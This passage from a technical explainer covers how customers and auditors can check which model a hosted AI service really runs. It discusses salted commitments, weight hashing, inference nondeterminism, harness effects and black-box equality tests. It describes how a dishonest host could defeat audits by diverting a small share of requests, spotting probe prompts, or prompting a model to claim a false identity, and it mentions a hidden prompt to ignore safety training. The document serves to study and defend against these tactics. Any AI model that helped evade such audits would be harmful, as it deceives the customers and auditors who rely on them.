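| Serving image | The packaged software that runs on the server | Public hash, or a commitment if the version is sensitive |
| Accelerator type | The chips on which the service may run | Plain text |

The provider would add a version number and a start date, and sign the root of the whole list.

Publishing a hash of secret weights does not expose them, because nobody can guess billions of numbers. But anyone with a copy of a model can hash it the same way and compare, so a customer could discover that a host's "own" model is an unaltered open one. Matching hashes also show that two services use the same weights. Customers will usually welcome this information, but a provider who wants to keep it private needs a commitment here as well.

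A hash doesn't hide a secret that has few possible values. Suppose a shop's system prompt ends with "Never offer a discount above 15%", and a customer knows all of it except the number. The customer can hash the prompt with every whole number from 0 to 100 and find the match within 101 tries. Even with ten million candidate prompts, a computer that checks a million a second needs at most ten seconds. Preimage resistance doesn't help, because the attacker hashes guesses instead of working backwards from the hash. A filter threshold with two decimal places or the name of a chip is just as easy to guess.

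A salted commitment prevents this. The provider picks a salt *r*, 32 random bytes, and publishes

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*)

where *m* is the prompt. Someone who guesses *m* correctly still can't confirm it without *r*, which has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values. To open the commitment later, the provider gives *r* and *m* to an auditor, who computes the hash and compares it with *c*. The provider can't open it to a different prompt, because that would require a collision.

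The salt in a commitment has to stay secret until the provider opens the commitment, unlike the salts that websites store next to hashed passwords. Each field also needs its own salt. If the prompt and the filter threshold shared one, opening the commitment to either would make the other guessable. Entries in a Merkle tree need separate secret salts too, because the proof for one entry exposes the hash of its neighbour. If a provider keeps the same commitment until the prompt changes, customers can see when it changes, though not how. If the provider used a fresh salt every day, customers couldn't tell whether the prompt had changed.

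### How finely to hash

Suppose the provider stores the weights in 40 files and then repacks the same numbers into 80. Every file hash changes, and so does the root hash, although the model computes the same function. To keep the identifier the same, the provider can hash the tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up each layer) in a fixed order, regardless of how they are split into files.

Sentry works this way because it hashes tensors after they reach GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi got identical hashes on four types of NVIDIA GPU. Their system can also hash each layer separately, so someone who fine-tunes part of a model can show that the other layers are unchanged. For ResNet152, an image model with 932 layers, per-layer hashing increased the signed record from 558 bytes to 294 kilobytes, which is still tiny compared with the model. Sentry can divide tensors into blocks in several ways,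 which generally give different hashes for the same weights, so the manifest has to state which method was used. The same applies to OMS tools, which can hash a file whole or in pieces.

Hashing tensors gives a quantised model a different hash from the original, because quantisation changes the numbers themselves. A hash also doesn't show how large a change was. Flipping one bit and retraining the whole model both produce an unrelated string, so a customer who sees a new weights hash knows only that the old tests may no longer apply.

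Changing other parts of the configuration does not change the weights hash. When Anthropic capped the length of Claude Code's answers in April 2026, a manifest would have shown a new system-prompt entry and the same weights hash. The misrouting of Claude requests in 2025 would be harder to detect from a manifest. Unless the manifest listed different software images or settings for the two groups of servers, it would need a routing field, and a field that listed only the intended routes would still not reveal the error.

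If a single root covered everything, customers would see constant changes, like the 223 fingerprints that Ristea and Mavroudis collected for "gpt-4.1" in two months, and would learn to ignore them. Separate entries let customers choose which changes to follow. A company that cares about refusals can watch the weights, prompt and filters and disregard new serving images, but it risks missing a fault in the serving software that also changes answers.

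A weights hash can't identify a product, because different products can share the same weights. According to Anthropic's system card of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share their weights and differ in their safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. Both would have the same weights hash, so a test showing that Fable 5.1 blocks a dangerous request would appear to cover Mythos 5.1 too. The card avoids this confusion by stating which of the two each section evaluated.

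Even the name "Mythos 5.1" covers more than one configuration. The card's summary says that the model has more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1, but the description of the testing says that it has none. Customers get access through separate programmes, one for the life sciences and another, due soon after the release, for cybersecurity, so two approved customers could have different filters. Claude Security, a code-scanning product open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, also runs on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The weights entry in a manifest would be the same in all these cases, but entries for the filters and system prompt would distinguish them.

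One product name can also cover two sets of weights, as it does when Fable 5 falls back to Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists some requests about chemistry and attempts to distil the model (train a copy on its answers) among the triggers. A manifest for Fable 5 would therefore need a ninth field containing the root of the Opus 4.8 manifest, and each reply would have to indicate which of the two roots applied.

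### Attaching a history to the model

Once a model has a root hash, other people can sign statements about it. *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a proposal by ralphbean on the signing project's GitHub page, follows a model from its maker through Hugging Face to a company that uses it. The company's security team signs a statement that it checked the model, and the quality team signs its test results. Both statements name the same root hash, and the production system looks for both before it serves the model. Part of this was still a plan, because Hugging Face did not yet sign the models it received.

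This arrangement ties a test result to exact bytes, which an ordinary benchmark table doesn't do. CoSAI proposes signed claims about a model's properties, such as its benchmark score, for the same purpose. For a hosted model, the tester should name the root of the full manifest, since products as different as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would share a weights hash.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) began with signed histories for photographs and video. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends them to models. A fine-tuned model's record lists the base model and the new training data as "ingredients", each with a hash. The record for an output can include the prompt and link to the model's record, so it comes closer than OMS to identifying what produced an answer, though the link is still the signer's claim. An Internet-Draft by Sharif,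 a proposal rather than a standard, would bind signing keys to particular running models, which would then sign every output.

C2PA's guidance allows two ways to record an answer from a model with a LoRA adapter, a small trained add-on that only works with its base model. A host can list the adapter as a fine-tuned model, or list the adapter and base model as an ensemble, for which C2PA has no guidance yet. Two honest hosts could therefore describe the same service differently. One of C2PA's sample records uses SHA-1 to hash the weights file, although researchers demonstrated a SHA-1 collision in 2017. A provider who copied that sample would weaken the protection against someone preparing two models with the same hash.

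Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, try to reduce reliance on signers' claims. In their system, from Intel Labs, each stage of training runs inside a trusted execution environment. Software there hashes every input and output, records what was done, and signs the record with a key from the protected hardware. Each record also includes the hashes of its inputs' records, so a verifier can trace a model back through fine-tuning to its base model and data. If a cloud company skipped a training step or swapped a dataset, it would leave a mismatch.

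The evidence for Atlas is thin so far. Spoczynski and colleagues tried it while fine-tuning two fairly small kinds of model, and report that it added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests. They also name weak support for attesting GPUs as an obstacle, which matters for large models because they are trained on GPUs or similar chips. If somebody poisoned a dataset before its first hash was recorded, Atlas would produce an accurate history of the resulting model without revealing the problem.

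The four approaches bind different things and move the trust to different people.

| Approach | What it binds together | Whom the relying party must trust |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's paper, using OMS | A list of file hashes and the signer's identity | The signer, and Sigstore's certificate authority and log if the signer used them |
| C2PA | A model or output, its listed ingredients and the signer | Everyone who signed a record in the history |
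| Atlas | The inputs and outputs of each training stage, and the system that ran it | The chip maker, the log's operator and whoever checks the records |
| Sentry | The tensors in GPU memory and the signed hash | The signer, and the machine that runs the check |

Sentry checks the weights closest to the moment of use, after they have reached the GPU. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the person running the check is honest, which is reasonable when that person has downloaded a model and wants to know whether it is genuine. With a hosted model, the provider runs the check on its own machine and the customer sees only the result. Gan and Ghodsi mention that a protected area on the GPU could relax this assumption, and a customer of a hosted model would need something like this before Sentry's result could count as evidence.

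## How the execution environment changes the output

Two replies can differ even when the weights hash is correct, the prompts are identical and the temperature is zero. This usually happens because the server rounds as it adds numbers, so the total depends on their order.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Models store most of their numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025 by an AI company, shows what this does to addition:

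(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, the computer can't store enough digits to add 0.1 to such a large number, so it drops the 0.1. In the second, the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains. The lab also added eight numbers, four values and their negatives, in 10,000 random orders. The true total is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all within 10<sup>−16</sup> of zero.

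A language model adds up thousands of products for nearly every number it computes, and the order of these additions can change between two identical requests. Text generation rarely uses operations whose result depends on which GPU core finishes first, so the cores' unpredictable timing, which people often blame, is unlikely to be the reason. When Thinking Machines Lab ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got the same bits every time.

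The order of the additions changes with batch size. The routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work to keep the chip's cores busy. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself, but in a small batch that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum into pieces and add the partial results at the end. The lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose partial totals reach about a billion. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a customer can neither see nor control. CPUs and TPUs have the same problem.

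Serving software also picks different kernels for different batches. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that two kernels can each add in a fixed order and still round the same sum differently. Reading the code doesn't reveal which kernels agree. In one of their tests, two settings of the attention kernel, which relates each token to the earlier ones, disagreed on 31 of 32 log-probabilities. In another, 18 settings of a different kernel gave bit-identical results. The output can also depend on whether the server reuses stored work from earlier in a conversation or starts afresh, because this changes how the additions are grouped.

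*DiFR* (2025) notes that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, other people's requests can affect which sub-networks process a token. Changing the accelerator also changes the arithmetic, since different chips suit different kernels. Gan and Ghodsi got the same weights hash on four types of GPU, but matching hashes don't guarantee that the four would produce the same output.

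Most of these differences have no visible effect unless two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose "Queens" scores 21.40 and "New" scores 21.39, and a different batch size can move each score by 0.02. The model may then choose "New" and continue a different sentence. A temperature of zero makes this worse, because the software always takes the highest-scoring token, however small its lead.

Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Since the answers split only two ways there, most of the 80 versions must have diverged later.

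Server load can also change a model's final answer. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B at temperature zero and three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the wording changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. About as many answers became wrong as became right, so accuracy varied by only 0.3 percentage points for each model, and someone who checked only the benchmark score would have missed the changes.

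### The cost of repeatable answers

The remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which adds up a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three operations in a model that involve long sums. Attention was the hardest of the three. A kernel that divides a text of 1,000 tokens evenly among four cores gives each core 250. Under a different load, it might use a different number of cores, which would move the boundaries between pieces. The lab's kernel always cuts the text into pieces of 256 tokens, leaving a last piece of 232, so the boundaries don't move. With all three kernels in place, the 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

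The new kernels were also slower. On one GPU, the smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the new ones. Thinking Machines Lab cut this to 42 seconds by improving the attention kernel, which is still 62% longer than with ordinary kernels, though the lab had made little effort to optimise for speed. The smallest performance loss its post reports is about 20%, for matrix multiplication alone. The overhead of about 5% sometimes attributed to the lab isn't in the post.

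SGLang, an open-source serving engine, added a deterministic mode later that month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster attention kernels, again for Qwen3-8B on one GPU, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The mode also makes random sampling repeatable by deriving the randomness from a seed that the caller sets. However, when Xin and colleagues tested a 2026 version, seeded outputs changed in all 20 cases where a neighbouring request used a different sampling method. The outputs stayed the same when every request used the same method, but a public API can't rely on this because its customers choose their own settings.

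Customers who don't need repeatable answers may also get slower service because of those who do. In a test from *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling ten ordinary requests when an eleventh arrived that needed deterministic output. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to about 415 tokens a second, 56% below the rate for eleven ordinary requests. LLM-42 instead generates text with the fast kernels, checks it under a fixed order of addition, and redoes the tokens that don't match. *CoRun* (2026) reports that a single batch-invariant matrix multiplication can take up to 36.2 times as long as a standard one, though this is the worst case for one operation and a whole service would slow down far less. CoRun pads batches to a fixed size so that ordinary kernels always do the same work.

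For larger models, the most detailed measurements come from Xin and colleagues, who served Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100 GPUs. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as its normal mode, and vLLM's equivalent mode took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. The highest figures partly reflect time spent waiting, because they come from overloaded runs in which the queue kept growing. Their system, Detent, keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes in advance the few settings that let the batch affect which kernel runs. It was 1% to 22% slower than normal at the median, depending on the workload.

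This much better result depends on tuning Detent for the traffic it will receive. With settings tuned for short chats, Qwen took 4.17 times as long on long documents as it did with the right settings. The tests also used recorded chats and simulated arrivals, so they don't show what happens on a commercial service whose traffic shifts during the day.

DeepSeek runs a large commercial service. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving. For attention, DeepSeek wrote two kernels that spread the work differently but add in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing the result. The report describes the kernels as having "minimal performance overhead", which the design makes plausible, but it gives no percentage, so outsiders can't tell how low the overhead is.

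These methods make outputs repeatable only within one setup. Detent's outputs match as long as the model, hardware, software and fixed settings stay the same. Spreading a model over a different number of chips can change the order of addition. SGLang's first deterministic release handled only one or two chips, presumably because two partial sums give the same total in either order, while three may not. According to vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), a set of kernels called TBIK addresses this problem. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* also reports exact agreement between two different programs, a training program and a serving engine, for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. An auditor could therefore reproduce a provider's output exactly with different software, if both sides used matching kernels.

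### The harness

A harness, the software that manages a model's context and tools, changes the model's input. This can affect the output much more than rounding, which changes the output for a given input. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. Its organiser, ARC Prize, published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

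| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% under the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, and the run cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000. The Provider Adapter's headline score of 99.9% came from a different effort setting. Even its lowest setting beat the best score under the Standard harness.

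OpenAI had made the same argument in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed old context. The official harness had discarded private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

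Batch-invariant kernels wouldn't remove a gap like this, because the model received different text in the two cases. An auditor could normally separate the effect of different input from the effect of batching by recording the model's exact input. With Astra, part of that input is reasoning that OpenAI keeps hidden, so even ARC Prize can't see all of it.

The customer may run the harness, in which case no manifest from the provider can cover it. A company that sees Astra's published score of 99.9% and then calls the model through its own simple loop has no good reason to expect that performance, even if OpenAI serves the same model. Anyone publishing a score needs to state the harness and effort setting as well as the model.

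### Exact match or tolerance

An auditor who has the weights can rerun a request and compare the results. *DiFR* points out that if the model, software and device are all fixed, one rerun is enough and the outputs should be equal. Any difference then means something in the configuration changed.

For this to work, the provider would have to add more detail to the manifest described earlier, which listed a serving image and a type of chip. It would also need to include the number of chips that share the model and any settings that affect the choice of kernel. Anthropic, which serves Claude on three kinds of chip, would probably need a separate reference for each and would have to state which kind of chip produced each reply. Most software upgrades would also require a new reference. Some cryptographic proofs avoid the rounding problem by using integers, but the computation they describe differs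 slightly from the one the chip performed.

Without a fixed environment, the auditor has to accept some differences. Comparing whole answers does not work, because two honest hosts of the same open model may never produce the same long answer. The auditor can avoid this problem by feeding the host's answer back into the reference copy and comparing log-probabilities token by token, but requiring exact equality is still too strict. When Xin and colleagues used a standard training program to recompute the log-probabilities of tokens from an ordinary serving engine with the same weights, between 1.0% and 47.7% matched exactly.

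The auditor therefore sets a tolerance *τ* and accepts a token if

|*ℓ*<sub>host</sub> − *ℓ*<sub>ref</sub>| ≤ *τ*

where *ℓ* is the token's log-probability. If *τ* is smaller than the differences between honest servers, the test accuses honest hosts. If it is large enough to spare them, any substitute that stays within *τ* also passes.

A lightly quantised copy of a model can be hard to distinguish from the original by its text alone. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four open models from that of their 8-bit copies, and accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Log-probabilities provide more information, if the interface returns them.

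The same problem arises for an auditor who compares only final answers. On the mathematics problems, load alone changed 33 of Qwen's 1,319 answers, or 2.5%, so an auditor might allow that much disagreement. Suppose a cheaper model gives a different answer on one problem in ten. A host could send a quarter of its requests to that model and change only 2.5% of the answers. Rounding noise would push the total over the limit, but the host can remove it by running deterministic kernels that match the auditor's reference. Deterministic inference therefore helps the auditor only if the host commits to it openly, so that the auditor can demand an exact match. If the host uses it privately, it can send more requests to the cheaper model without exceeding the limit.

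## Recognising a model from its outputs

Few hosts commit to a reproducible setup, so an outsider who doubts that a model is the one the host names can usually examine only its replies. Some tests match the replies to the most similar known model. Others check whether the replies could have come from the same source as those of a trusted copy. Nearly all of these tests work without the host's help.

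### Finding the nearest known model

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Many models learn their name and maker in training, so a tester can send "Who are you?" a few hundred times and search the replies for words such as "Llama" or "Meta". Cai and colleagues put such questions to four open models and their 8-bit copies, 500 times each. The replies gave the family and the developer but nothing more specific. When asked directly about size or precision, the models were right less than 5% of the time and often refused or made up a figure. The test would therefore miss a host that sold a large Llama model and served a small one.

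The host can also dictate a model's answer when a user asks what it is. Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a system prompt saying that they were Llama, made by Meta. The models generally answered accordingly, apart from an occasional reply that contradicted the prompt.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies a model by asking questions written to bring out differences between models, rather than asking directly which model it is. The tester sends a fixed set of questions, originally eight, and records each one with its answer. A separate machine-learning model, trained on such records from known models, then picks the most likely version. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) reports that an automated search for better questions reached 93.89% accuracy with three questions. It also describes a defensive filter that alters each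 answer while largely keeping its meaning, which made LLMmap much less successful.

Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap as their matching test on 24 reseller endpoints. It can only match an endpoint to a model in its library, so it suits a tester who already has a short list of candidate models.

A tester can also train a classifier on ordinary text. Sun and colleagues (2025) reported that such classifiers tell different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on 10,000 texts from each version of a model. None could tell 8-bit quantised copies from the originals, so quantisation seems to leave a model's writing style unchanged.

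Benchmark scores are not much better at exposing quantised copies. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Cai and colleagues measured 78.17% for Llama-3-70B and 77.84% for its 8-bit copy. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the copy scored higher, 33.21% against 29.55%. One small model, Llama-3-8B, showed a clear drop when quantised, from 20.43% to 15.24% on competition mathematics. But a host that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can blame a modest drop on the temperature.

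### Testing whether two sources are the same

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a narrower test, whose hypothesis is that replies from the interface have the same distribution as replies from a trusted copy of the model. The tester sends both the same prompts with the same settings and collects several replies to each prompt. The tester doesn't need to guess what else the host might be running.

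The test needs a measure of how alike two replies are, called a kernel. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a very crude one, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token or character. From it they compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here *k* is the kernel, E means an average, *y* and *y*′ are replies from the trusted copy, and *z* and *z*′ are replies from the interface to the same prompt. Suppose two replies from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two from the interface at 14, and one from each at 10. The discrepancy before scaling is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sources were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the discrepancy would be near zero.

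To find out whether a discrepancy of 6 is large, the tester can run a permutation test. The tester pools all the replies, shuffles them, splits them into two groups and recomputes the discrepancy, repeating the shuffle, split and calculation perhaps 1,000 times. Shuffling removes any real difference between the groups, so the recomputed discrepancies show what chance alone produces. If 20 of the 1,000 shuffles give 6 or more, the *p*-value is 0.02, and a tester working at the usual 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the sources are the same.

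A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked copies. The test detected all complete model swaps except some within the Llama family, such as Llama-3.1 8B for Llama-3.1 70B, where its power was about 75%.

They then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version, so that hosts using 16-bit weights would not be penalised. Eleven failed. The most expensive single test cost $0.93. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but they were also less varied than expected, which a different decoding setting could cause even with the right weights.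 Every endpoint run by Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of that company.

It is much less clear that the test can catch an 8-bit copy. Gao and colleagues found it weak only against 16-bit copies. When Cai and colleagues ran it on smaller models with 8-bit copies, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is how often a test at the 5% level reports a difference when there is none. Both groups used 25 Wikipedia prompts, replies of up to 50 tokens and a temperature of 1, so the disagreement is hard to explain.

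Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt to the interface only once. The tester must have the weights, because the local copy does most of the work:

1. The tester sends a prompt to the interface once and to the local copy *m* = 100 times.
2. The local copy scores every reply. For each token, it looks up where that token stood in its own list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm of that position, and averages over the reply. A reply made only of first choices scores zero.
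3. The tester computes *r*, the share of the local replies that score lower than the interface's reply, with ties broken at random.
4. The tester repeats this for *n* = 100 prompts.

If the interface runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones, so the values of *r* spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, something differs. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the bunching, with *r*<sub>(i)</sub> for the *i*-th smallest value:

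*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ( (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*<sub>(i)</sub> )²

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests using 100 requests to the interface for each. They varied the quantised copy's share of the answers from 0 to 100% and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. A test with no ability to detect the quantised copy would score 0.05.

| Copy served in place of the original | Rank-based test | MMD |
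|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test helps with 4-bit copies, but neither test is much use against 8-bit ones. Both do far better when the change affects the model's behaviour more. The rank-based test scored between 0.858 and 0.895 when a hidden system prompt told the model to ignore its safety training.

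False alarms are also a problem. MMD flagged Hugging Face's Mistral service in every trial because the service dropped a space at the start of each reply. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to about 21%. Even moving the same Llama model to a different type of GPU made MMD reject in 14.2% of trials and the rank-based test in 9.4%, against an expected 5%. Before accusing a host, a tester should run the test between two machines known to be running the same model.

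A flagged result also applies to the sample as a whole. As *DiFR* notes, both tests check replies against a distribution, so neither lets a customer identify which model wrote a particular answer.

### Log-probabilities and cheap monitoring

Different outputs at temperature zero do not show that two services run different models, because rounding and differences in serving software are enough to change the text. Cai and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B at this setting, sending 100 queries to several API services and to their own machines, and the outputs never matched exactly.

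Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone. Comparing them requires the tolerance described in the previous section, because the same weights gave slightly different values on two serving programs and two types of GPU. The comparison is also possible only if the host returns them. In March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 for each token, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock returned none.

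Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used log-probabilities to watch an interface for changes over time. Their prompt is the single letter "x" and they ask for one token back. They do this ten times in each of two periods and average the log-probability of every token that appears in the returned lists. With *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> for the averages of token *i* in the two periods, the test statistic is

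*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>|

where *n* is the number of tokens. A permutation test then shows whether *S* is larger than chance would make it. Averaging deals with the noise, since the numbers fluctuate around a stable mean as long as nothing changes.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. They scored each method by how well it separated altered models from originals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a short algebra test and 0.670 for MMD, and could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling with their method would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for MMD. The lower figure corresponds to one request an hour, so collecting the ten replies for one side of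 a test takes ten hours.

The study monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Chutes had 11 likely changes across 71 endpoints, and Fireworks had nine across only 14. These could be any kind of change, including new serving software or different GPUs, and the method doesn't distinguish between them. It also works only where the interface returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to many hosts, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them.

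Newer methods avoid this limitation. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the first token of a reply, without its log-probability. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, prompt models to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list. Models choose some options more often than others, and these patterns differ between models. A tester sends five such questions repeatedly, making 250 requests in total, and compares the answer frequencies with those from the official API. The five *p*-values are then combined using a method that can detect a strong difference on one question even if the other four show none.

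Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and report high detection rates across all 240 possible swaps. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. But for some models, even a minor change to the requested settings made the correct model fail the test.

### When only some answers are swapped

If a host sends a fraction *f* of requests to a cheaper model with distribution *R*, the replies follow the mixture (1 − *f*)*P* + *fR*. MMD is the distance between the average features of two distributions' replies. The mixture's average lies on the line between those of *P* and *R*, so if *P* and *R* are a distance *D* apart, the mixture is only *fD* from *P*.

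Gao and colleagues define MMD as the square of this distance, so it shrinks from *D*² to *f*²*D*². When there is no difference at all, the estimate from *N* replies still varies by chance, by about *c*/*N* for some constant *c*. The tester can detect the mixture only when the signal is larger than this:

*f*²*D*² > *c*/*N*, or *N* > *c*/(*f*²*D*²)

The number of replies needed therefore grows as 1/*f*². At *f* = 0.2, the tester needs 6,250 replies, 25 times the 250 needed for a complete swap. The rank-based test follows the same rule, because mixing multiplies the bunching in *r* by *f* and the Cramér–von Mises statistic squares it.

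Cai and colleagues measured the effect on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models by mixing in answers from 8-bit copies. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the power of the test fell to about 5%, no better than chance. They conclude that random substitution defeats the test, which is right for a fixed number of replies, but a tester can buy more. Gao and colleagues paid $0.14 for their most expensive Wikipedia test, so twenty-five times as many replies would cost $3.50.

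At *f* = 0.01 the same test would need 2.5 million replies and cost about $1,400. But a host that diverts only 1% of its requests saves hardly any money, so anyone cheating for profit has to divert enough requests that testing is affordable. Someone who instead wanted to give harmful answers to a few users could keep *f* tiny, which would make the test more expensive.

The 1/*f*² rule also assumes that the two models give broadly similar answers at different frequencies. If the substitute sometimes writes something that the genuine model almost never would, one such reply is strong evidence, and the tester needs only about 1/*f* times as many replies to see one. Such replies are more likely from an unrelated model than from a quantised copy.

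Miao and colleagues go further and estimate *f*. Suppose the official model picks "blue" 70% of the time, a cheaper one picks it 20% of the time, and the reseller's endpoint picks it 60% of the time. These rates fit exactly if the cheaper model answers 20% of requests (*f* = 0.2). Other models could produce the same 60% with other values of *f*, so the method looks for the model and the value of *f* that best fit the answers to all the questions together. They have shown this only in simulations built from recorded answers, with *f* the same for every request.

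### Tests that a host can recognise

A host can select which requests go to the cheaper model instead of choosing them at random. Cai and colleagues describe a host that compares each incoming prompt with known test questions, by exact match or by similarity, and sends suspected tests to the genuine model, from which it can also fetch correct log-probabilities. All other requests go to the cheaper model, so the tester can't detect the substitution, however many replies they buy.

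Most of the tests above would be easy to spot.

| Test | Requests to the interface | What the host could look for |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 8 | A fixed set of odd questions |
| MMD | 250 | The same 25 prompts, about ten times each |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 in each period | A one-letter prompt with a one-token limit |
| Favourite letters, numbers and colours | 250 | Five short questions, repeated dozens of times |
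| Rank-based test | 100 | Prompts from a public dataset, with replies cut off at 30 tokens |

The usual countermeasure is to send probes that look like normal traffic, drawn from a private set that the tester keeps replacing. If the host can't tell probes from customers' requests, it has to treat them alike, so the audit measures what customers get. For this reason, the test designed by Zhu and colleagues never repeats a prompt and takes its questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

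WildChat is public, though, so a host could store all of it and check each request against it. A tester would have to use fresh prompts and normal reply lengths. A host can also sort customers by account age, spending, region or time of day, and a new account that sends 100 unrelated questions in an hour stands out even if each question looks normal. On a service for AI agents, short chat questions would stand out too. *AgentProv* (2026) proposes testing such services on the tools the model chooses. It applies a version of MMD to how often the model picks each option in a set of prepared situations.

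For open models, a customer can run the rank-based test without sending any probes that the host could recognise. The test needs only one reply to each prompt, and the customer already has thousands of those. The customer can take a random sample of past requests, run the same prompts on a local or rented copy of the model, and compute *r* from the replies already on file. This only requires keeping the exact prompts and settings.

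A host that knows how a test works could still send the cheaper model only those prompts on which its answers would look typical. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their method against such a host. Hiding the probes also doesn't help if the test lacks statistical power. A host that serves an 8-bit copy to everyone doesn't need to know who is testing, because on the evidence so far the tests mostly can't detect the copy.

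### Closed models

When the weights are secret, the tester has no copy of the model to compare with. If the suspect is a reseller, the tester can compare its answers with the official API's instead, as Miao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did. This shows only whether the reseller's answers match what the provider was serving under that name at the time.

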